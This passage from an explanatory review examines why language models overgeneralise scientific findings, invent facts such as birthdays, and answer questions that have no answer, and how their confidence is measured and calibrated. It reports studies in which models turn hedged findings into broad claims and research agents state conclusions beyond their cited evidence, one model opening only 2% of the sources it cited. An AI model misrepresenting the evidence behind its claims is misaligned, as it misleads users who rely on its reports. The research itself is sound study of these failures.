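A third possibility is that models treat generic wording as a sign of a solid finding. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, and collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each of the 18 conclusions had three forms: a generic such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Each survey contained six conclusions in each form. Respondents rated, on five-point scales, how widely a conclusion applied (from only the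 people studied to all people), how credible it was, and how likely they were to follow it up, which the researchers call impact.

Overall, respondents read the generics as applying more widely than the past-tense versions (by 0.36 points) and the hedged versions (by 0.30 points). The groups rated the generics differently, and the table gives each group's difference from the 192 laypeople, who had at most a bachelor's degree.

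| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

The psychologists and biomedical researchers were more cautious about findings close to their own work, but experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. Both models were less cautious than laypeople.

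The past tense also narrowed the models' ratings less than it narrowed laypeople's. The gap between the models' and laypeople's ratings of how widely a conclusion applied was larger for past-tense conclusions than for generics, by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 points for DeepSeek. A model that treats "statins reduced" and "statins reduce" as nearly equivalent could easily swap one for the other in a summary.

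These ratings do not prove that broad summaries arise this way. Peters and colleagues did not ask the models to summarise anything, and they describe their results as correlational. The survey also did not separate what a sentence claims from whether the claim is true, so a high rating may mean that the model has learned from other studies that the finding holds widely, as is plausible for statins. DeepSeek's responses often cited established knowledge to justify a rating.

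DeepSeek also shows that a model's ratings may not match its writing. It rated the generics as applying more widely than any other group did, but when asked how best to report a significant result of medium size, it chose "this study suggests that" 56% of the time. Of the people who made a choice, 64% chose the same wording. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. The ratings might therefore help to explain ChatGPT's summaries, but they predict DeepSeek's poorly.

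### Whether a broader summary is a worse one

Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether summaries departed from the original text, and did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that a summary is supposed to interpret, and that many readers would reasonably draw some of the same inferences. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can be justified and make science easier to understand. But they argue that a user who asks only for a summary should get the original's claims, so any change of scope is a fault.

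Their examples of overgeneralisation vary in seriousness. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated with" less cancer in adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed "was" to "is" and kept the restriction to adults with obesity, which would mislead few readers. The dulaglutide summary left out doses and a time limit that a doctor would need. Each counts as one overgeneralisation, so the percentages don't measure how often the broader wording was misleading.

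Grawitch also argues that abstracts are an unfair baseline, because authors write them cautiously and save their broader interpretations for the discussion section. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, found signs of the opposite. He had GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, rate how strongly articles from eight journals stated their main result in each section. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. But the model rated the strength of the claims, not their scope, and Peters and Chin-Yee used none of these journals. Grawitch may well be right that the abstracts in their medical sample were cautious, since only a fifth of them had a generalised conclusion.

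The human baseline was cautious. Specialists write *Journal Watch* for other specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices might exaggerate more. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues suggests that the media inflate about 30% of the scientific findings they report. The odds ratio of 4.85 is therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot is worse than a newspaper. The ratio of 6.72 avoids this problem because it compares the summaries with the articles they summarise.

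The reliance on medical texts is a more serious limitation. For the older models, subtracting the medical counts from the totals for all 200 abstracts gives the results for the multidisciplinary journals. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of those abstracts had 91 generalised conclusions, compared with 88 in the originals. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 88, Claude 2 had 86 and Llama 2 had 83. Nearly all the net widening was therefore in medicine, partly because so many of the other abstracts already had generalised conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical abstracts and articles, which they chose because an overly broad claim there can affect patient care. The range of 26% to 73% should therefore not be applied to summaries of physics or economics.

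### Evidence on models released since late 2025

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on models released since late 2025. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same generalisations. He calls this test anecdotal, and it covers only one text.

In a larger study, Belem and colleagues had five recent models, including GPT-5.4-nano and a Claude 4.5 model, paraphrase single sentences that reported scientific findings. Another model judged that between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed how certain the finding sounded. Across their rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise certainty than to lower it. Raising certainty is a different error from widening a claim, since a summary can keep "in 80 nurses" and still turn "may have helped" into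 "helped".

*Faithful by Design* (2026) rated clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six qualities. The models did worst at avoiding claims that could not be traced to the trial record.

The closest match is a study of research agents, which search for sources and write reports with citations. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted each report's main conclusions, collected evidence for and against them from the cited documents, and had a model score how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. On their largest set of questions, 27% and 29% of conclusions from two versions of GPT-5.6 went materially too far, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The scores also penalise reports for ignoring conflicting evidence, and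 when the scoring model judged that a conclusion went materially too far, a human annotator agreed only 62% of the time. Still, the Claude models did worse than the GPT models, so the 2025 advice to choose Claude may no longer hold.

Agents can also draw overly broad conclusions because they have not read their sources. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the documents it cited. When Singha Roy and colleagues put the full documents in the prompt, the share of its conclusions that were too broad fell only from 61% to 51%, on a slightly smaller set of questions. Adding an instruction to match claims to the evidence reduced the share to 25%. This was a better result than the general request for accuracy had produced in 2025.

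## How familiar patterns lead to confident wrong answers

A model asked for the retired surveyor's birthday, unlike one summarising a trial, has only what it learned in training, and the training text may not have included the date. But that text contained many sentences in which a name is followed by "was born on" and a date, so the model has learned what an answer should look like.

### Why predicting text leads to invented facts

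Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts its training text well will produce false statements even if every sentence in that text is true. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A predictor that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but if it writes whole sentences about who ate what and when, nearly all of them will be false. Pretraining optimises a language model for this kind of prediction, and developers then use the model to write text.

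The argument covers only arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which can't be worked out from a rule. It doesn't cover questions like whether 572 is smaller than 120,523, which someone can answer without having seen those two numbers compared before.

The number of errors to expect depends on how many facts the training text left out, which can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the text does not contain that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source should therefore also have about a 20% chance of being new.

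A model that is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense states birthdays that weren't in its training data about as often as new text from the same source would. It can get these right only by luck, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be false.

Kalai and Vempala argue that facts appearing only once may be common even in a text the size of the web, because developers deliberately remove duplicates from training text and because documents such as the minutes of public meetings are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. In their hypothetical example, half of all posts about who ate what state a fact that appears nowhere else, so a calibrated model would invent about half of what it wrote on the subject.

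### The bound, with birthdays

Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In their setting, each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. A question is a singleton if exactly one of the N training examples answers it, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Whatever the training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

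err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of wrong responses, |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model gives a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. The theorem's upper bound shows that some calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20%. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would subtract 90 percentage points, making the lower bound useless.

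Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of "birthday facts" appear once, base models (those that have had only pretraining) should get at least 20% of them wrong. The 20% has to be a share of statements, not of people. Suppose the text states the birthdays of 20% of people once and everyone else's at least twice. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements that appear only once, then cannot exceed 0.2/(0.2 + 1.6), or 11%. If 2 million people have their birthday stated once and 8 million have it stated five times, there are 42 million statements and the singleton rate is 4.8%. The guaranteed minimum error rate is then only about 2%.

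The bound also assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Questions about Einstein's birthday therefore carry a lot of weight, and a user who asks mainly about people the text rarely mentions should expect far more errors. The errors fall on people whose birthdays never appeared in the text, and the number of singletons only indicates how many such people there are. The model need not get the singletons wrong, since it could memorise a date it had seen once.

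Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text has no false statements and that each fact can be written in only one way. They expect more errors without these assumptions, so the bound is a minimum. The version by Kalai and Vempala also requires that unseen claims are, on average, equally likely to be true. According to *Innovation* (2026), a later mathematical paper on the same question, Kalai and Vempala also considered a weaker condition that lets this probability vary by a limited factor.

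### What calibration has to do with it

The bound includes the term δ to allow for a model that always answers "I don't know". In the birthday example, δ compares how often the model gives responses to which it assigns a probability above 1/364 with how often those responses occur in the training text. If the model says "I don't know" for every unfamiliar name, it gives a high-probability response where the text would have given a date. This raises δ to about 20%, and the bound falls below zero.

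A model is therefore calibrated in this sense when its probabilities match how often statements appear in the training text, which is different from its confidence matching its accuracy. This is also a weak requirement, since a model that gave every possible response the same probability would meet it.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises the average surprisal of the training text. If the model gave its high-probability responses too much probability in total, scaling them all down slightly would lower the average surprisal. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which this scaling would change the average, so δ should be near zero in a model that can make this adjustment and has finished training. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But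 Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem requires a different kind of calibration from what multiple-choice tests measure.

Post-training need not preserve calibration, so it can break the link between predicting text and making up answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They blame the errors that remain after post-training largely on benchmarks that reward guessing.

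The theorem explains why a model gives a date, but it does not imply that the model is confident in that date. A calibrated model would still give 14 March a probability of only about 1/365, however flatly it stated the date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. A model that was confident in one date would probably have repeated it.

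### Errors on facts that do have a pattern

The singleton bound is a special case of a more general result, which relates writing a true statement to recognising one. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can take the test if the examiner counts an item as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_test is the share of items that the model misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid responses, then

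err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

For someone whose birthday never appeared in the training data, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as invalid, including the right one. Half the test consists of correct birthdays, and the model misclassifies all of them, so err_test is 1/2. The inequality then implies that almost all the birthdays it writes for such people will be wrong.

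A model that is too simple can fail the test even when the training text contains everything it needs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from only the two words before it. It cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", because the two words before the gap are "out of" in both. If it answers "her mind", it gets the second sentence wrong, and it will be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences however much text it trains on.

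Modern models can take in the whole sentence, but they sometimes answer as if they had missed a word. The singleton bound does not cover these errors. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get a fact wrong if the training text repeats it often or if it can be worked out from a rule. They also see no such reason for errors in summaries, because a system could check each summary against its source and discard the unfaithful ones. Overly broad summaries must therefore have another cause.

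### When a common association displaces a condition in the prompt

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied questions with more than one condition. They asked OLMo-7B, an open model, to name outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When they asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it answered Albert Einstein. These answers fit the more familiar part of each question but not the rest.

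They call this knowledge overshadowing. In the question about scientists, let A be "AI scientists" and B be "female". A overshadows B if the model gives nearly the same probabilities to its possible answers whether or not B is in the prompt:

p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

Because OLMo's training text is public, Zhang and colleagues could count how often it mentioned the competing conditions. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones, so the model may simply have lacked the information. For the question about Einstein, they counted 11,365 affirmative mentions and 7,265 negative ones, a modest imbalance. These are a few chosen prompts, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

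To control the imbalance, the researchers fine-tuned five models on invented facts, with 10 to 100 examples of a common association for each example of a rare one. In a location task, for example, five statements about unrelated events might have the answer "Dubai", while a sixth, about a company moving its headquarters, has the answer "Istanbul". They then asked about the rare case and counted how often the model gave the common answer. The table gives this rate for Llama-2-7B, divided by the rate at which it answered the common questions correctly.

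| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Where an event happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| A person's gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Questions containing "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

"Dubai" would be the best guess for an event the model had never encountered, just as "it flies" is the best guess about an unfamiliar bird. The model errs because it answers with the pattern even though its training included the exception.

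### How the error rate grows with the imbalance

In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which removed any influence from earlier training. They varied the ratio of common to rare examples, P, from 2:1 to 100:1, and fitted the relation

R = α log(P/P₀)

R is the error rate, measured as in the table, α is a constant that sets how steeply R rises with the ratio, and P₀ is the ratio at which the predicted rate is zero. Because the relation is logarithmic, multiplying the ratio by a given number always adds the same amount to the error rate. For example, going from 2:1 to 10:1 should raise the error rate as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1.

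The earlier results roughly agree. On the location task, a straight line on the logarithmic scale from 51.2% at 10:1 to 74.4% at 100:1 would pass through 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, compared with measured rates of 59.4% and 67.8%. The fit is worse for the time task, where the same method overestimates the middle two rates by about 4 and 5 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also used the relation to predict error rates for models with up to 13 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 50% might have been 54%. This is good evidence that the relation is not limited to random tokens. But it cannot hold at every ratio, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate cannot exceed 100%. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, Llama-2 and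 Mistral had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100:1.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to competition between facts, not just to the rarity of one of them, and their design partly supports this. In their example, the training set for a 2:1 ratio has two common statements and one rare one. If larger ratios only add common statements, as this suggests, the errors increase even though the rare fact appears as often as before. The experiments do not show whether a model would also get a fact wrong if it appeared 1,000 times and a competing fact appeared 100,000 times, which is closer to the case of penguins and birds in real training text.

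Errors also rose with the logarithm of the rare condition's relative length, which Zhang and colleagues measured as the number of tokens in the whole prompt divided by the number in the distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of the seven words, "singer", rules out a politician, so the ratio is 7. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly answered that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive when the box was opened. When they described the box at greater length, still saying that the cat was dead, the model answered 50%, the familiar answer for a living cat.

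They also report that larger models make more of these errors. In the 2024 time task, the rate at 100:1 was 70.5% for Llama-2-7B and 26.3% for Pythia-410m, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters, but these models differ in more than size. Within the Pythia family, the average rate on random tokens rose only from 77.3% for the smallest model to 82.1% for one about 17 times larger, so size on its own may matter little.

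A method for reducing these errors gives further evidence about their cause. The researchers removed one word at a time from the prompt and measured how the model's probabilities changed. If removing "African" from a question about a famous African researcher barely changes them, the word has little influence on the answer. They then scored each answer by the logarithm of its probability with the word minus the logarithm of its probability without it, which favours answers that depend on the word. On their own time task, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 41.4% to 65.0% without any training. The rare condition must therefore have affected the probabilities, even when the effect was too weak to change the answer. On a public dataset in which a document contradicts what the model has learned, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 26.8%, so most answers were still wrong.

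Because the researchers chose the ratios, the experiments show that imbalance causes the errors in small models trained on artificial facts. For large commercial models, the only evidence is anecdotes such as the one about the cat, because their training text is secret. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can precisely count how often a real corpus expresses a fact in ordinary language.

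### Internal signals for familiar names

Neither account explains why a model sometimes says "I don't know". In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside a model for a difference between names it knows and names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

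They then used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best features made this distinction for all four kinds of name. For example, the main "unknown" feature was active for an invented film called "20 Angry Men" but not for "12 Angry Men". These features were clearest in the middle layers. As expected, the "unknown" features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training ended.

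To test whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while the chat version of the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so it could no longer produce the "unknown" feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent details about a player who does not exist.

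This is causal evidence, and the comparison with ten randomly chosen features makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance would have had the same effect. But the changes were about twice the size of the model's normal activity in those layers, so they show what the features can do more clearly than how much they affect the model in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

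The researchers found the features in the base model, before any fine-tuning on refusals, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training seems to have connected "I don't know" to a signal that pretraining had already produced. In Gemma, the "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, and the model normally uses that attention to retrieve facts about the named entity.

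*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how internal features influenced one another as the model answered, then checked the results by suppressing or activating features. They found a circuit that is active by default and makes the model decline to answer. Features for known names switch it off. The researchers hypothesise that many hallucinations occur when a name is familiar enough to switch the circuit off but the model has not learned the requested fact.

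This would explain why a half-familiar name is riskier than an unfamiliar one. If the surveyor shares her name with a famous singer, the name could switch off the refusal even though the model has never seen the surveyor's birthday, because the signal depends on the name rather than on whether the model has learned that fact about her.

Ferrando and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. In Gemma, adding or removing the "unknown" feature had larger effects than strengthening the "known" feature. If known names worked mainly by switching off a default refusal, strengthening the "known" feature should have reduced refusals a good deal. Gemma and Claude may work differently, or the one "known" feature they strengthened may be only part of Gemma's signal. The evidence for Claude is also limited to prompts on which the tracing worked, which were about 25% of those tried, according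 to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, an online summary of the research.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

A model may also detect that a question has no answer and still give one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model leans towards answering before it has written anything. At that point the model has a score, called a logit, for every token that could come first, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Some tokens begin phrases such as "don't know" or "insufficient evidence", and the researchers treat all the rest as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is

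Δ(x) = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

A positive margin means that the model gives the best answering token a higher probability than the best abstaining one. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which makes the answering token about 26 times as probable. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

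The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. It used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ has questions whose answers nobody knows, SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages that may not answer them, and MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, one of which may be missing.

The margin was usually higher for answerable questions. The mean AUROC was 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. The models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

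Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models encode information about unanswerability but do not use it. This is true on average but may not be true of every failure. With an AUROC of 0.81, the signal still overlaps considerably between answerable and unanswerable questions, and the 27% may include many questions on which it was weak or missing. The models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable held-out questions, so the problem is not simply that they answer too readily.

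### Early commitment and late correction

The margin is a sum of contributions from the parts of the network, so the researchers could look for the parts that matter most. They attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this in two runs, one with added pressure to open all the gates and one with added pressure to close them. Parts whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close were classed as promoting commitment, and parts whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open were classed as promoting abstention. The researchers call these two groups together the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which made up 2% to 12% of the parts in each model.

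The parts of the network that promote answering tend to come earlier. Even on unanswerable questions where the model eventually abstained, the running total of the parts' contributions moved towards answering for roughly the first 80% of the layers, then dropped sharply. On questions that the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and then dropped too late to cancel the rise.

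Doubling or tripling the output of the abstention-promoting parts made the models abstain more. On held-out questions, the share of unanswerable questions they leaned towards answering fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they leaned towards abstaining on rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the commitment-promoting parts had the opposite effects. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting parts by 10 or more nearly eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but even multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting parts by 1,000 did not eliminate answers to unanswerable ones.

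These interventions show that the circuit influences the decision, but the evidence for the labels given to its two halves is weaker. Removing the commitment-promoting parts should have made the models abstain more, but 31.7% of cases switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these parts also carry the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, since removing them reduced the mean AUROC by 0.17. This is plausible, because the gates were trained to improve that separation. It also means "early commitment" is too simple a description of what these parts do.

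The circuit contains information that the models do not fully use. A small classifier given the circuit's activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. A similar classifier given activity from randomly chosen parts outside the circuit also scored 69%, so the improvement comes from the selected parts and not just from adding a classifier.

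These findings concern questions that cannot be answered from the information given, or by anyone. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that do have answers, such as the surveyor's birthday, so it is unknown whether the same circuit governs those errors.

### Invented birthdays and false universal claims

These mechanisms explain an invented birthday much better than they explain a model's agreement that all ducks lay eggs. Whether all ducks lay eggs follows from what the training text contains about male ducks, so it is not an arbitrary fact. The general inequality doesn't explain the agreement either, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1, which cancels the rest of the bound. Kalai and colleagues' separate result for such questions applies to models that cannot tell true answers from false ones, but the GPT models usually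 gave the right answer when asked about the exceptions directly.

The internal signals are not much more informative. "Ducks" is a familiar word, so a familiarity signal would at most explain why the model answers instead of abstaining. The commit-abstain margin has the same limitation. "Yes" and "no" both count as answering tokens, so a model that accepts "all ducks lay eggs" could have the same margin as one that rejects it.

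Overshadowing is the best candidate explanation. "All" is one short word in an otherwise very familiar sentence, and generics outnumber universal claims by about 38 to 1 in the MGEN collection. Both facts should make a model answer as if "all" were missing. This would fit Kirkpatrick and Sterken's finding that adding "all" to a premise made almost no difference to the models' answers, and GPT-4's success with "all" in logic questions about invented kinds, where no familiar sentence could overshadow it. The closest experiment used questions containing "not", another short word that reverses the right answer, and it produced the highest error rates in the table.

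Zhang and colleagues did not test quantifiers, though, and a loose reading of "all" explains much of the same evidence. Asking about "every individual duck, male or female" would not separate this explanation from overshadowing, because the longer phrase rules out the loose reading but is also harder to overshadow. A better test would train a model on text about an invented kind of animal, varying how often the text says that the animals sing and how often it says that not all of them do. If overshadowing is the cause, the model should accept "all of them sing" more often as the first statement becomes more common relative to the second. A loose reading of "all" gives no reason to expect this.

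## Measuring confidence and calibration

A developer can use a model's confidence to withhold wrong answers only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A calibrated model would give an invented birthday a very low probability, but a wrong answer that follows a familiar pattern, such as "birds fly", can get a high probability. Whether the developer would notice this depends on how they obtain and check the confidence.

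### Ways to obtain a confidence

The cheapest measure uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens as it wrote. For an answer of T tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean:

p̄ = exp((1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ | question and earlier tokens))

One measure of confidence is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so an answer whose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a confidence of 0.6. This needs no extra computation, but many commercial providers do not release token probabilities. The result also depends on the answer's wording and length. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and it is unclear how to turn the token probabilities into a confidence that the capital is Paris. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang,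 Li and colleagues (2026) found that one model gave almost no wrong answers at a confidence of 0.95 or more, largely because it answered in full sentences, in which words such as "the" and "official" lowered the mean.

A second method, called P(True), shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compute it from the model's scores (logits) for the tokens "True" and "False":

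P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of "True" − score of "False"))

Scores of 3 and 1 give a P(True) of 0.88. The method requires one more short run of the model and access to the scores. It may also favour the model's own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

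Anyone can ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, which adds only a few tokens to the reply. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) describes a model that was "93% sure" that Geoffrey Hinton had received a 2010 award that went to Michio Sugeno. A model generates the percentage like any other text, so the number may depend as much on how the prompt asks for it as on how likely the answer is to be right. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of stated confidence.

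Researchers can also draw several answers to the same question and use the share that agree as a measure of confidence. This works without access to the model's internals, but drawing 50 answers takes roughly 50 times as much compute as drawing one.

Semantic entropy is a refinement of this method. The researcher draws several answers at a temperature above zero, and another model sorts them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy of the groups is then

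H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a researcher asks ten times where the retired surveyor was born, and the model answers "Leeds" three times, "She was born in Leeds" three times, "York" twice and "Hull" twice. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.95. If the researcher skipped the grouping, the two ways of saying Leeds would count as a disagreement and the entropy would be 1.37. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. Entropy is not a probability, so it can rank answers, but no one can check its calibration until they have converted it to a scale from 0 to 1.

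A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states (its internal activity as it answers) to predict whether the answer is right. Probes take very little compute to run, but training one requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong. A probe trained on one kind of question may also do worse on another.

### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

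Suppose a model gives these six answers:

| Answer | Confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sparrow flies | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| The swift flies | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| The island rail flies | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| The peacock flies | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| The wild turkey flies | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| The kiwi flies | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the accuracy of each bin with its mean confidence:

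ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy of bin b − mean confidence of bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. With ten bins of equal width, the three confidence levels fall in separate bins. Two of the three answers at 0.9 are right, a gap of 0.233. Both answers at 0.6 are right, a gap of 0.4. The one answer at 0.3 is wrong, a gap of 0.3. Weighting the gaps by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 gives an ECE of 0.30.

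The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The squared errors in the table add up to 1.24, so the Brier score is 0.21. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

AUROC measures discrimination, which here means the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Higher is better. The four right answers and two wrong ones make eight pairs. The kiwi answer has lower confidence than all four right answers, which gives 4 points. The rail answer ties with the sparrow and swift answers, which gives 1 point, and has higher confidence than the peacock and turkey answers, which gives none. AUROC is therefore 5/8, or 0.625.

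These scores can rank models differently. If a second model gave the same six answers but assigned each a confidence of two-thirds, its ECE would be zero, because four of the six are right. Its AUROC would be 0.5, the value expected from guessing. A third model might give every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. Its AUROC would be 1, the maximum, but its ECE would be 0.32, because its average confidence is nearly 0.99 and its accuracy is 0.67. A developer could use this third model safely by withholding every answer with a confidence below 0.985, but its confidence scores would badly mislead a user who took them literally.

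The Brier score responds to both properties. If an answer's true chance of being right is q and the model reports p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. The second term depends on how well the model's information separates right answers from wrong ones, and reporting the true probability cannot reduce it. Terven and colleagues therefore caution that a better Brier score does not by itself show better calibration.

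### How binning affects the result

The ECE of the six answers depends on the choice of bins. With two bins divided at 0.5, the five answers with confidence 0.6 or 0.9 share a bin. Their mean confidence is 0.78 and their accuracy is 0.80. The overconfidence about the rail nearly cancels the underconfidence about the peacock and turkey, so ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.07. With a single bin, it is 0.03.

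Using too many bins on a small test can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. The kiwi answer is alone in its bin, so the bin's accuracy can only be 0 or 1 and can't match the answer's confidence. A calibrated model usually gets an answer wrong when its confidence is 30%, yet one such wrong answer alone in a bin counts as a calibration error of 0.3. Bin edges also matter, because a change in confidence from 0.699 to 0.701 can move an answer to a different bin.

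ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure for this reason, and also report a smoothed version of ECE that has no hard edges. Smoothing removes the jumps between bins, but it still averages over all the questions that received a similar confidence.

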